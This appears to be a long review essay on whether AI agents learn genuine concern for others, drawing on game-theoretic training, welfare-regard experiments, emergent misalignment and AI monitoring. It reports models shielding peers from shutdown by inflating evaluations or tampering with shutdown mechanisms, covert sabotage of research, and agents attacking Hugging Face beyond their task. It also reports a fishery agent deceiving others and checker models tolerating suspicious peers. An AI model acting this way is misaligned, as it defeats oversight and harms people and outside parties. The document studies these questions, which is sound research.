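Agents trained this way lost little to greedy partners and cooperated fairly well with each other. When Piche and colleagues froze one of them and trained a new model to earn as much as possible against it, the new model learned to cooperate. A model trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it. The exploiting model sometimes claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

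The method isn't yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, broke down and produced malformed output. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

In these results, cooperation carried over to new partners, including some trained to exploit the agent. But each agent was playing the game it had trained in, and it treated its most generous partners worse than they treated it. With a partner trained on summed rewards, the Advantage Alignment agent got 44.9 and the partner got 37.1. In Split No-Comm, it got 134 with a scripted cooperator, which got 102.7. The cooperator would have got only 68.3 with a greedy partner. But the agent still took more than a fair share from a player that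 would never punish it, which suggests that its fairness to others depended partly on what they could do in return.

### Models without this training

Most language model agents haven't had special training in social dilemmas. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put six released models into four dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In one-off games, five of the six defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The sixth, an older model called GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the dilemmas and about a fifth of the time in the other.

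They then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation advantageous. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all players cooperate. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
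| Same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner every round, with the partner's recent record | 0.32 | – |
| The same, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 0.23 | – |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts that reward or penalise particular moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, selfish players can sustain full cooperation under all of these rules except the one-off game. But the models cooperated much less when their partners kept changing, even though they could see how each new partner had behaved. More information about the partner's history slightly reduced cooperation.

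When models explained why they had cooperated, they most often cited maximising their own points and finding an equilibrium. This is reasonable, since the researchers had instructed them to be selfish. *CoopEval* therefore measures how well models recognise when cooperation is in their interest, but it gives little evidence of how they would treat others without that instruction, which the next section covers.

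A contest at a machine learning conference in 2024 changed both the partners and the setting. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe entries from 25 teams. Every team used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote a program that controlled what the model remembered and how it approached each decision. Nobody trained the model itself. There were five kinds of situation, all played out in text:

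- friends choosing which pub to go to;
- merchants haggling over fruit;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
- contestants playing a series of dilemmas on a reality show.

Teams could practise on public versions, and the organisers then tested their agents in 14 new scenarios with different places, times, numbers of players and co-players. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the average agent scored 0.43. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used as a baseline. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

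Several teams reported that their agents did much better in practice than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been fitted too closely to the practice scenarios. Nobody had adjusted the model's weights, so any such fitting was probably in the programs that people wrote. The final scenarios also changed the partners and the setting together, so the average score can't show which change hurt performance more.

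Even a high score would be weak evidence that an agent cares about others, because the organisers designed the scenarios so that agents could reach their own goals only by finding arrangements that also benefited others.

### From one game to another

A stricter test is to train an agent in one game and then change the payoffs. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using rewards based on ethical theories. A duty-based reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, while a utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The duty-based penalty was the same however much the partner lost, so only the utilitarian reward depended on the partner's welfare.

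The trained models then played four other repeated games with two players and two options, and some of their strategies carried over. Training with moral rewards could also make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model learned something general. The results for the utilitarian reward give a more specific reason for doubt, because the model trained on it kept cooperating even where this lowered the joint payoff. That can happen because the options in these games have no meaning apart from their payoffs. For example, the payoffs might be:

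| | Training game | Test game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first option | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| One chooses each option | 4 for the second option, 0 for the first | 0, 0 |
| Both choose the second option | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

A model that had learned to pursue a high total for both players would choose the first option in the training game and try to get both players to choose the second in the test game. A model that had only learned to choose the first option would do just as well in training but badly in the test. The model Tennant and colleagues trained may have learned only that habit, or it may have learned to pursue a high total but failed to work out the new payoffs. They could have distinguished these possibilities by asking it which outcome gave the players more in total.

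Practice in one game can also hurt performance in another. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took language models through a series of increasingly complicated games meant to teach cooperation. This curriculum lowered the models' payoffs by 27.4% in a game where players contribute to a shared fund and can punish one another. By contrast, letting players send each other a single word raised cooperation in a four-player Stag Hunt from 0% to 48.3%.

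### From games to other tasks

*Pedagogical Games* makes the boldest claim of carry-over. It fine-tuned a language model on games described only in numbers, with explicit moral rewards and no moral language, then tested the model in unrelated interactive environments. Training reduced harmful actions there by up to 35%.

Training on repeated public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a group, produced the improvement, but training on two-player reciprocity games didn't. This may be because a rule such as "copy your partner's last move" works well in a two-player game but is harder to apply in a group, so training on group games may favour a broader approach. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

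A drop in harmful actions in a different kind of task is better evidence of a general change than success in another matrix game, because a habit of choosing one option over another wouldn't transfer to a task without those options. But the drop could reflect either concern for others or general caution, since a model that did less of everything would also do less harm. To tell these apart, researchers could count how often the model helped without being asked, especially when helping put it at a disadvantage.

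### Pursuing the wrong aim competently

An agent can fail in a new setting because it lacks the skill to do well there, or because it competently pursues an aim that only happened to match the intended one in training. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. It can happen even if the designer's reward is exactly right, because aims that lead to the same actions throughout training earn the same reward.

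An agent trained on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split could learn to be honest about its hand and let the winner have all the coins. The designer then announces that each coin is now worth 10 to the player with the losing hand and 1 to the winner. An agent with poor skills might misread the hands or ask for a random number of coins, whereas one with the wrong aim would read the hands correctly, negotiate politely, and make sure all ten coins went to the winner. The players would get 10 between them when they could have had 100. Further practice at the original game would only make the agent better at getting the coins to the winner.

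Tests with new partners can't detect the problem, because the same moves that helped the old partners also help the new ones. A rule that ignores the partner's welfare can even match concern exactly. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* describes language models fine-tuned on a preference inspired by Kant, in which an agent considers what would happen if everybody acted as it does. A simple version of this preference is

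(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner made the same move

where κ says how much weight the agent gives to this imagined case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperation is worth 3 against a cooperating partner and defection is worth 4 − 3κ. Against a defecting partner, cooperation is worth 3κ and defection is worth 1. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases when κ is above 1/3.

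That is the same threshold as for the altruism weight λ. An agent with κ = 0.5 and an agent with λ = 0.5 would both cooperate with every partner in that game, so testing them with more new partners would not tell them apart. But they would behave differently toward a partner who has no moves to make. Imagining that the partner made the same move would change nothing for the agent with κ = 0.5, so it would act selfishly. The agent with λ = 0.5 would still help if the benefit was more than twice the cost.

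### A partner who can't repay and wants something different

A test of concern therefore needs to remove the agent's self-interested reasons to help and make its usual way of helping the wrong one. Suppose an agent has learned to cooperate by watering its neighbours' fields. Watering takes 1 point from the agent and gives the neighbour 4, and the neighbour later returns the favour. In the test, the agent meets a neighbour whose field is flooded. This neighbour can't return favours and will never meet the agent again, and nobody else will find out what the agent did. Watering would now take 2 points from the neighbour, while draining the field would give it 4. Either action would take 1 point from the agent.

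| What the agent has learned | Training: dry field, favours returned | Test: flooded field, no favours | Effect on neighbour in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help when it pays | Waters | Does nothing | 0 |
| To water fields | Waters | Waters | −2 |
| To give neighbours weight (λ above 1/4) | Waters | Drains | +4 |

The test needs to change both the neighbour's ability to repay and what the field needs. If the neighbour couldn't repay but the field was still dry, an agent that watered out of habit would look the same as one that cared. If the field was flooded but the neighbour could still repay, a selfish agent would have a reason to drain it.

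Some results above resemble one half of this test. The Advantage Alignment agents took more from partners that never punished them, as a partly self-interested agent would. The utilitarian model kept cooperating even when that lowered the joint payoff, as a model with a fixed habit would. Neither result is conclusive, because the generous partners in Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split still made moves that affected the agent, and the utilitarian model may not have understood the new payoffs.

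Researchers would need to rule out such misunderstandings before drawing conclusions from the flooded field. They could ask the agent which action the neighbour would prefer, and reward it separately for a correct answer. An agent that answered "drain it" and then watered the field would have understood the neighbour's preference but pursued a different aim. If it answered "water it", it would have misjudged the preference, and researchers would learn little about its concern for the neighbour. In the first tests, the agent should be able to see exactly what the neighbour gains and loses. Researchers could then hide this information and see whether the agent tries to find it.

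They could also raise the penalty for draining the field to measure how much weight the agent gives the neighbour. An agent with a fixed λ would drain the field as long as the penalty stayed below 4λ, so one that stopped at a penalty of 2 would be acting as though λ were 0.5. If the agent stopped at a very different penalty when the neighbour got the same benefit in another form, such as food or shelter, a single λ would describe it badly.

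The test situations would have to stay out of training, since an agent trained on flooded fields could learn to drain them. Researchers would need many versions in which partners want different things and need different kinds of help. An agent could still pass all of them by following a general rule of finding out what its partner wants and providing it. That rule would be far more useful than a habit of watering, but it could fail with partners whose wants the agent couldn't recognise.

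A language model might also detect that the story looks like a test of kindness and act kindly for that reason. Researchers could make this less likely by placing the choice inside a longer job, such as managing a farm's accounts. The model would then have to find the flooded field itself and spend part of a budget it had been told to save.

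## Do language models show concern for others, and what changes it?

Tewolde and colleagues told their models to be selfish. Researchers can test how a model treats others without that instruction by giving it an ordinary job, letting it see someone in difficulty, and leaving it to decide whether to help. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) built seven such situations in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, with another language model as the one in difficulty.

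Welfare regard has been defined as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm something that could have welfare, for its own sake and regardless of its usefulness. This is nearly the same as prosocial concern, but it also covers things that may not have welfare, such as language models. Nobody knows whether a language model can be better or worse off, but a model might still act for another model's sake, just as a nurse might speak gently to a patient who may be unconscious.

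### Help between models

The four main settings are:

| Role of the tested model | What happens | What counts as regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A reviewer posts hostile comments on a subagent's code | Comforting the subagent or reporting the reviewer |
| Coworker | The tested model's jobs fill a queue, so another agent can't run its own | Giving up places in the queue |
| Peer | Another agent writes on a shared channel that it is stuck on a proof | Comforting it or offering help |
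| Researcher | A user asks for an experiment that might be bad for the model it studies | Raising concerns, refusing, or adding protections |

In the other three, the tested model shares different resources with a coworker or monitors conversations between agents.

Cassel and colleagues tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Averaged over all the settings, Claude showed regard 38% of the time and the others between 27% and 32%. These averages combine very different behaviour. Grok gave up places in the queue more often than any other model but never comforted the struggling peer. Gemini offered that peer practical help in 29% of sessions, yet showed almost no regard for the subjects of its experiments. Claude offered comfort more readily than resources, and GPT did the opposite. Claude's lead therefore depends partly on what the researchers chose to count.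 (All three have ties to Anthropic, which makes Claude.)

Some kinds of help are also better evidence of concern than others. A kind word is weak evidence because it takes only one sentence, which a tiny λ or politeness would be enough to produce. Giving up a place in the queue is stronger evidence because it slows the model's own work before a deadline. The researcher setting is informative because the user's request never suggested that the subject might need protection. Claude still gave the subject a way to leave in 29% of the experiments built around impossible tasks, compared with 18% for GPT and 2% for Gemini. In 15% of them, Claude also wrote a message telling the subject afterwards that it had been in an experiment.

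### Need, cost, role and family

An agent that gives weight to another's welfare should help more when the need is greater and less when helping requires a greater sacrifice. Claude did both. In one version of the peer setting, the researchers scripted the peer's messages to express five levels of distress. Claude stayed on its own task when the distress was moderate or lower, but nearly always abandoned the task to help when the distress was high.

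One experiment varied how much Claude had to give up to help another agent. Claude monitored conversations in which one agent was abusing another, and was told how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. It always intervened when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. This pattern describes only three of the six conversations. In the other three, the number made no difference. The result also isn't a clean measure of λ, because Claude might decline to intervene out of concern for agents in the unreviewed conversations who need help too.

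The other model's size also mattered. When Claude designed experiments on 66 models, it expressed more concern for those whose names suggested more parameters (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly). When a user asked it to make a false promise to a very small model, it reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". This pattern is sensible if larger models are more likely to have welfare, though nobody has established that they are.

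Claude's role had a much larger effect on whether it helped than concern for the recipient would explain. When agents shared computing capacity, Claude nearly always gave some up if the prompt made it responsible for allocating capacity among everyone, but almost never if the prompt made it responsible for its own service's backlog, even though the other agent's need was the same. Similarly, across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the models comforted a subagent they managed 43% of the time but a struggling peer only 14% of the time. People's duties also affect whom they help, but it will be hard to rely on a disposition to help that one sentence can switch on or off.

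Claude also favoured other Claude models, showing regard for them 48% of the time, compared with 36% for models from other companies. To find out why, the researchers swapped the models' names in a setting where agents compete for supplies. Claude gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8", but only 15% of the time to Opus 4.8 labelled "GPT-5.5". The label had a significant effect, while the actual model did not. Claude had rated the two models as about equally capable, so the label probably didn't work by changing how competent Claude thought the other agent was.

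Gemini also favoured its own family, whereas Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated the rest. A single λ can't describe any of these models, because how each one treats others depends on who they are, as it did with Ana, who helped her friend and ignored a stranger.

### Why only apparent regard?

Cassel and colleagues say that they measured *apparent* welfare regard, because several other motives would produce the same behaviour. Some of them would come apart in further tests:

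| Possible motive | Why the model helps | A test that would separate it from concern |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of distressed text | To make the messages stop | Let the model hide the messages instead |
| A habit of answering requests | Someone asked | Show the need without a request |
| A shared goal | The other agent's success serves the same project | Make the other agent's task useless to the project |
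| A broad sense of self | The other agent seems to be part of it | Change the other agent's name and keep its need the same |

The relabelling experiment was a test of the last kind, and changing the name had a large effect. A sense of shared identity could explain this, but so could greater trust in models that reason alike.

A model's statement that it acted out of concern is weak evidence that it did, because its stated reasons may leave out something that strongly affects its choices. When Claude gave supplies to an agent labelled as Claude, it usually said that this was efficient. When it refused an agent with another label, it usually said that it had to focus on its own task. Across all the settings, in transcripts where the other agent was a Claude model, Claude admitted to being influenced by that agent's identity in about 10% and never mentioned identity in about 71%. The researchers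 could read only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned identity more often.

The models might also have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. They expressed this suspicion in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but a model can act on a suspicion without expressing it.

### What models read about people

A name on a label changed how Claude treated another agent within a single conversation, but training text could have a more lasting effect. Companies publish reports on how people use their AI systems, including for fraud and other misuse, and much of this text will end up in the training data of later models. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested whether such descriptions change how a model treats people.

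They started with 1,625 realistic uses of AI, such as a researcher surveying a field, and had a language model write four matched sets of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents about them. The sets differ only in the motive that most users have:

- In the prosocial set, researchers use AI to make findings available to the public.
- In the antisocial set, they use it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.
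- In the self-advancing set, they want to build expertise and further their careers.
- In the task-focused set, they just want the survey finished.

Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set, with three training runs per set. The copies came to endorse the claims about users in their training data. The antisocial copies also rated the world in general as less good and less safe.

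The researchers then gave the models a trust game. The model starts with $10 and can send any whole number of dollars to another player. The experimenter triples what it sends, and the other player can return some of the money. If the other player returns a share r, each dollar sent brings the model 3r dollars and leaves the other player with 3(1 − r). A model with altruism weight λ should therefore send money when

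3r − 1 + 3λ(1 − r) > 0.

If r is above 1/3, even a selfish model gains by sending. If r is zero, a model should send only when λ is above 1/3.

In some versions, the model saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had been fair or exploitative. In others, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player kept the rest. These are the average amounts sent, in dollars:

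| Who decides the return, and the record | Prosocial training | Antisocial training |
|---|---|---|
| Person, fair | about 8.6 | 7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, fair | about 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Random device, fair | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The antisocial models sent almost nothing to a person with an exploitative record but $7.2 when a device had the same record. In both cases, a player would have kept most of the money. If the models had simply cared less about others' welfare, they should have sent little in both. They seem to have learned to distrust people, particularly those who use AI assistants.

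The models' choices don't quite fit their expectations either. When asked separately how much they expected back from an AI user with a fair record if they sent $10, both groups said about $15. A selfish model that believed this would send the full $10, since r is then 1/2. Under the formula, only a model with λ below −1/3 would keep its money. So the antisocial models were either spiteful towards AI users or didn't use their own forecast when they decided. The prosocial models were also inconsistent, sending nothing to a person who had exploited others three times but $4.3 to one who had done so ten times.

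The dictator game tests concern more directly, because the other player can't return anything. The prosocial models gave an AI user more on average than the antisocial models did, as they would if training had changed λ. But the antisocial models' giving varied considerably between training runs, so this result is less certain than the ones about trust.

Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiments with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and report that nearly all the main findings held. OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training. But the antisocial version expected slightly more back ($13.2 versus $12.6), so lower expectations can't explain why it sent less. It also sent less than the original OLMo, whereas both trained versions of Qwen sent more than the original Qwen. When a random device had an exploitative record, the prosocial OLMo sent more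 than the antisocial one, the reverse of what Qwen did.

The distrust also affected ordinary requests. The antisocial Qwen models attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. Despite this suspicion, the antisocial models helped with harmful requests more than the others did.

### One bad agent in a shared fishery

The researchers then put the models in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month.

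| Group of five | Groups that lasted 12 months | Average months lasted |
|---|---|---|
| All original Qwen models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| All prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| All antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

A single antisocial agent ruined every group it joined. In the first month, it took 23.3 tons on average, while everybody else took 10. In every run, it privately planned that month to mislead the others. When it promised to respect a limit, it broke the promise with its next catch 82% of the time. In one run, an antisocial agent called Luke agreed to a 10-ton limit, planned to take 12, and worked out in advance how to pass the extra off as a mistake.

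A patient selfish agent would have done better by cooperating, so selfishness alone doesn't explain Luke's overfishing. He caught 30 tons in the first month and 15 in the fourth, when the lake collapsed. If he caught the 12 tons he planned in each of the two months between, his total was 69. Ten tons a month for a year would have given him 120. The researchers had told every agent to maximise its own long-term income, so Luke failed at his own task as well as harming the others. The other four were visibly keeping to 10 tons, so he had little reason to take what he could before they stripped the lake.

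For the same reason, the survival of some groups is only weak evidence that their members cared about each other. The original models sustained the lake when instructed to look after themselves, which is possible because restraint serves an agent's own interests. The fishery results show that antisocial training destroyed this cooperation, but they can't show that prosocial training made an agent care about the others.

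The all-prosocial groups did much worse than groups of original models, so giving every agent a kindly view of people wasn't enough to keep a group going. This may be a side effect of the training. The trained models sometimes wrote passages that read like documents or failed to answer in the required format, and further practice reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. Four original models may be able to make up for one trained model's failures, but a group of five trained models has no original models to do this.

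The OLMo results only partly match Qwen's. Replacing one agent had similar effects, but groups of original OLMo models collapsed about half the time, so there was no stable group to disrupt. The all-prosocial and all-antisocial groups also followed a different pattern.

### What in the documents did it?

The antisocial documents describe AI assistants taking part in bad behaviour, so the models might have learned to imitate the assistants rather than to distrust the users. To test this, Kumar and colleagues wrote a new antisocial set with almost no description of the assistants' behaviour. Models trained on it still ruined all 15 fisheries they joined. Models trained on text about misbehaving AI systems let 5 of 15 groups reach the end of the year and rarely planned to deceive anyone. Stories about misfortunes that were nobody's fault didn't make models suspicious of users either, so a gloomy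 tone probably wasn't responsible.

Even a small share of antisocial text in training can change what models believe about users. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text and ordinary web pages the rest, models endorsed the antisocial account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web pages alone. The effect on behaviour was less regular. Models trained on the two antisocial sets learned the same beliefs equally well but sent different amounts in the trust game.

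These experiments complicate the division between how much an agent cares and what it thinks its partner wants, because an agent also has beliefs about its partner's character. An agent that expects to be exploited may withhold help that it would give to someone it trusted, which from outside looks like a low λ. Better evidence about its partners might change its behaviour more than further training in kindness would. But five earlier requests that revealed a user's purpose had no effect on how the antisocial models judged an ambiguous request, though they did change the other models' judgments.

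### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change how a model treats people even if it never mentions them. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write code with undisclosed security flaws made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that the model got worse on all six benchmarks. Deception rose by 23 percentage points, the largest change. The paper suggests that the model may treat supplying flawed code without saying so as a kind of deception, which would explain why training on such code also made it lie more.

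Results for other models are mixed. The same paper tested models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS families and found that few became broadly misaligned. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores in all four models it examined, two GPT models and two large Qwen models. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since the papers tested different models and a model's average score can drop without the model becoming badly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers, so the damage seems to depend on the original model as well as the new data.

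*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models with better initial alignment tended to deteriorate more. This may be partly because a model that starts with a high score has further to fall. Even so, good behaviour before fine-tuning does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

Chua and colleagues (2025) found no emergent misalignment when they trained Qwen3-32B on insecure code, but Kumar and colleagues found that documents about exploitative users lowered the same model's alignment ratings. A model that stays aligned after one kind of narrow training may still become less aligned after another, so a developer can't rule out this weakness by testing with insecure code alone.

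### Making "you" and "me" more alike

If narrow training can make a model's conduct worse across many situations, perhaps equally narrow training can improve it. Some neuroscientists think that people empathise by representing others' experiences in much the same way as their own. Drawing on this idea, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried to produce a similar overlap in language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024).

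A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. The method works as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that are the same except that one is about the model and the other about someone else. In one pair, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself, or Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations at one chosen layer.
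3. Subtract one set of activations from the other, square the differences and take the average. This is the training loss.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss.

If the activations were (2, 0, 1) for the first prompt and (1, 0, 3) for the second, the squared differences would be 1, 0 and 4, and the loss, their mean, would be about 1.67. A loss of zero would mean the layer had the same activations for both prompts.

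In the test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. Both want to steal the same expensive object, but only the model knows where it is. Bob asks which of the two rooms it is in. Naming the wrong room counts as deception.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 3% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. After the training, they could still nearly always say where Bob would think an object was when he had seen it somewhere other than its actual location, so they hadn't simply begun to confuse one person's beliefs with another's. The two larger models also stopped lying in a treasure hunt that hadn't been part of the training, but Mistral still lied in more than 99% of cases.

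A model can become less deceptive without becoming more concerned for others. It could pass the burglar test by learning to name the room with the expensive object whoever asks. If that room had a rotten floor and Bob didn't know, a model following this rule would still send him in, whereas one that cared about him would warn him. Deception can also come from concern, as when someone lies to a burglar to protect a neighbour's jewellery.

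The method may also teach the wrong way to estimate what a partner wants. In the training prompts, Bob always wants exactly what the model wants, so the model gives him the right room by answering him as it would answer itself. Mohamed and colleagues' agents took the same shortcut when they judged others by what they themselves would have earned in the others' place. The shortcut works as long as both want the same things. If Bob had come for the cheap object, a model using it would send him to the wrong room.

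### Should AI systems care about one another?

Most developers want models to care about people. Whether they should also want models to care about each other is disputed, because some safety measures depend on AI systems not siding with each other.

Developers often have one model check another's work. If the checker reports something suspicious, the developer may retrain the other model or shut it down, and a checker that gives weight to the other model's welfare may count either as harm. Suppose sabotage would do 10 units of harm to people, a shutdown would do 4 units of harm to the other model, and the checker assigns probability q to sabotage. If it gives harm to people full weight and harm to the other model a weight of λ, it reports when 10q is more than 4λ.

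| Checker's λ towards the other model | Reports when its suspicion exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |

A checker that has some regard for the other model lets more suspicious behaviour pass than one that has none, even if both care equally about people. If it favours its own model family, it also holds different models to different standards. A developer could partly offset this by making the response to a report less drastic. If a report led to a pause whose harm to the other model was only 1, a checker with λ = 1 would report at 10%.

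Some evidence suggests that models protect each other. Cassel and colleagues report that Potter and colleagues (2026) found that all eight leading models they tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for instance by inflating its evaluation or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. They also cite a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged research that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw consent, after the researchers had written the start of its response to express concerns about welfare. Neither result proves that the models acted out of regard for the other model, and nobody has yet shown that models with more regard for others collude more.

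Cassel and colleagues saw no secret sabotage in their own experiments, but models sometimes openly refused an experiment or added protections to it. In experiments on impossible tasks, models added protections 43% of the time when the user was merely curious, 33% when the user was measuring emotional instability, and 3% when the user was measuring whether models cheat. The researchers judged the last two kinds of experiment the most valuable for safety, and in those only Kimi refused, about 1% of the time. This is reassuring about those experiments, but a model that will depart from its instructions for another model's sake might do so where the stakes are higher.

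The case for regard starts with AI systems increasingly working in groups. A manager with no regard for its subagents may try to coerce them, and agents that treat each other badly can get into escalating conflicts or leave shared problems for others to solve. Models may also behave more predictably when other agents treat them well. If models have welfare, much of it could depend on how other models treat them. Cassel and colleagues are unsure which side has the better argument, and think that both too little and too much regard could be dangerous.

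In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the agents knew this was outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's work would be useful and because they "had a general inclination to help their 'peers'". METR didn't investigate how this inclination arose in training, so its cause is unsettled. It may have been altruism or a habit reinforced in training, or the agents may have regarded the whole group as a single self. Whatever the cause, they helped one another at the expense of a company outside the group, so a test that measured only how they treated their peers would have made them look considerate.

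## Would an agent raised to help many kinds of agent also care about humans?

An agent that learns to find out what each new partner wants, and to provide it, might treat a human as just another partner. Its designers would then never have to write down what humans value. The argument for raising an agent this way has four premises:

1. Agents trained among partners with widely varied values will learn to work out what each partner wants.
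2. Some of these agents will come to serve those wants for the partner's own sake, and designers can select the ones that do.
3. Tests in simulated worlds will show which agents would still do so once they were powerful and had no reason to pretend.
4. The disposition will extend to humans.

Jacob Cannell (2022) gives the fullest version of this argument in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. LOVE stands for "learning others' values or empowerment", and a simbox, or simulation sandbox, is a sealed virtual world. He wants developers to test designs for human-level AI in simboxes before using them in the real world.

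### From self-interest to concern

Cannell's agents start out selfish. A new agent knows too little to serve anybody, so it needs a drive that makes it explore and learn. Empowerment can supply this drive, because control over the future is useful for almost any later goal. The agent then develops in four steps:

1. It learns about the world by pursuing its own empowerment.
2. It builds models of what others want, because it has to predict them in order to compete and cooperate.
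3. A mechanism connects those models to the agent's own utility function.
4. What others want gradually replaces the agent's own power as the thing it pursues.

Cannell thinks the second step takes almost no extra work. The third is harder, because designers can't know in advance where in a huge network the models of others will form. He believes brains solve a similar problem with crude inborn detectors. A baby has one that responds to something like a simple smiley face. It recognises faces poorly, but it is active at about the same times as the better face circuits the baby later learns, so the brain can use the match to find those circuits and connect them to inborn behaviour. As a short cut, engineers could train a first generation of agents, find the circuits that represent what others want, and build a trimmed copy into the next generation as its detector.

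An agent that switches to altruism too early may never learn enough about the world or about others, while one that switches too late may already be powerful and selfish.

The finished agent maximises a weighted average of other agents' utilities. Cannell would give more weight to altruistic agents, and perhaps to those the agent understands better. Both rules could put humans at a disadvantage. Suppose the agent sets each weight by multiplying a score for altruism by a score for understanding. A familiar simulated partner that scores 0.9 on both gets a weight of 0.81, while a human who scores 0.6 for altruism and 0.5 for understanding gets 0.30. The agent would then let the human lose 2 points of utility so that the partner could gain 1.

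### The final test

In the last and largest simulated worlds, agents grow up, compete and cooperate until one of them gains overwhelming power. The winner can bring all the others back to life and empower them permanently, but only by dying itself, or it can keep its power and leave them dead. Panels of people score its behaviour, with tools for reading its thoughts. The agents never see these scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. (The developers do see them, and could still end up choosing designs that only look kind.)

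A large population makes the final test easier to pass. If 1,000 others would each gain as much as the winner gives up, the winner saves them at any λ above 1/1,000. Passing would rule out indifference and hostility, but an agent with such a small λ could still harm a single person who was in its way.

The agents must not know they are being tested, because an agent that expects to be judged has a selfish reason to behave well. Cannell would therefore raise them in worlds without computers or even the idea of computation, with magic in place of technology. He would also keep out religions in which a god rewards altruism after death, since believers would have the same selfish reason to behave well. He admits that such religions are common in human history, but finds some encouragement in Confucianism and Greek philosophy.

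Developers would mainly take the agent's design from these tests and use it in one more training run outside the simulation, where a new agent would learn from human culture. That agent would not have to extend its concern from simulated partners to humans, but the design would have to produce concern in both settings. Cannell also allows for moving some trained agents out of the simulation, and those agents would have to extend their concern to a kind of partner they had never met.

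### Kindness as a small addition

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, suggests that connecting an agent's models of others to its motives may be fairly easy. People simulate one another all the time. Two people carrying a table across a room can each take a different end without discussing it, because both can predict what they would have agreed. Sotala hypothesizes that kindness is this simulation plus a small extra component that makes it rewarding to think of the other person getting what they want. If so, ordinary progress in AI would supply most of what a system needs to care about people, because following instructions well already requires simulating what they want.

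One of Sotala's own examples shows how much depends on the extra component. If a despot and a servant carry the table, the servant takes the end with the longer walk. He may hate the despot, but to avoid punishment he still has to predict what the despot wants. The Overcooked agents that learned to cook for tomato lovers were in a similar position, because they adapted to their partners to score points.

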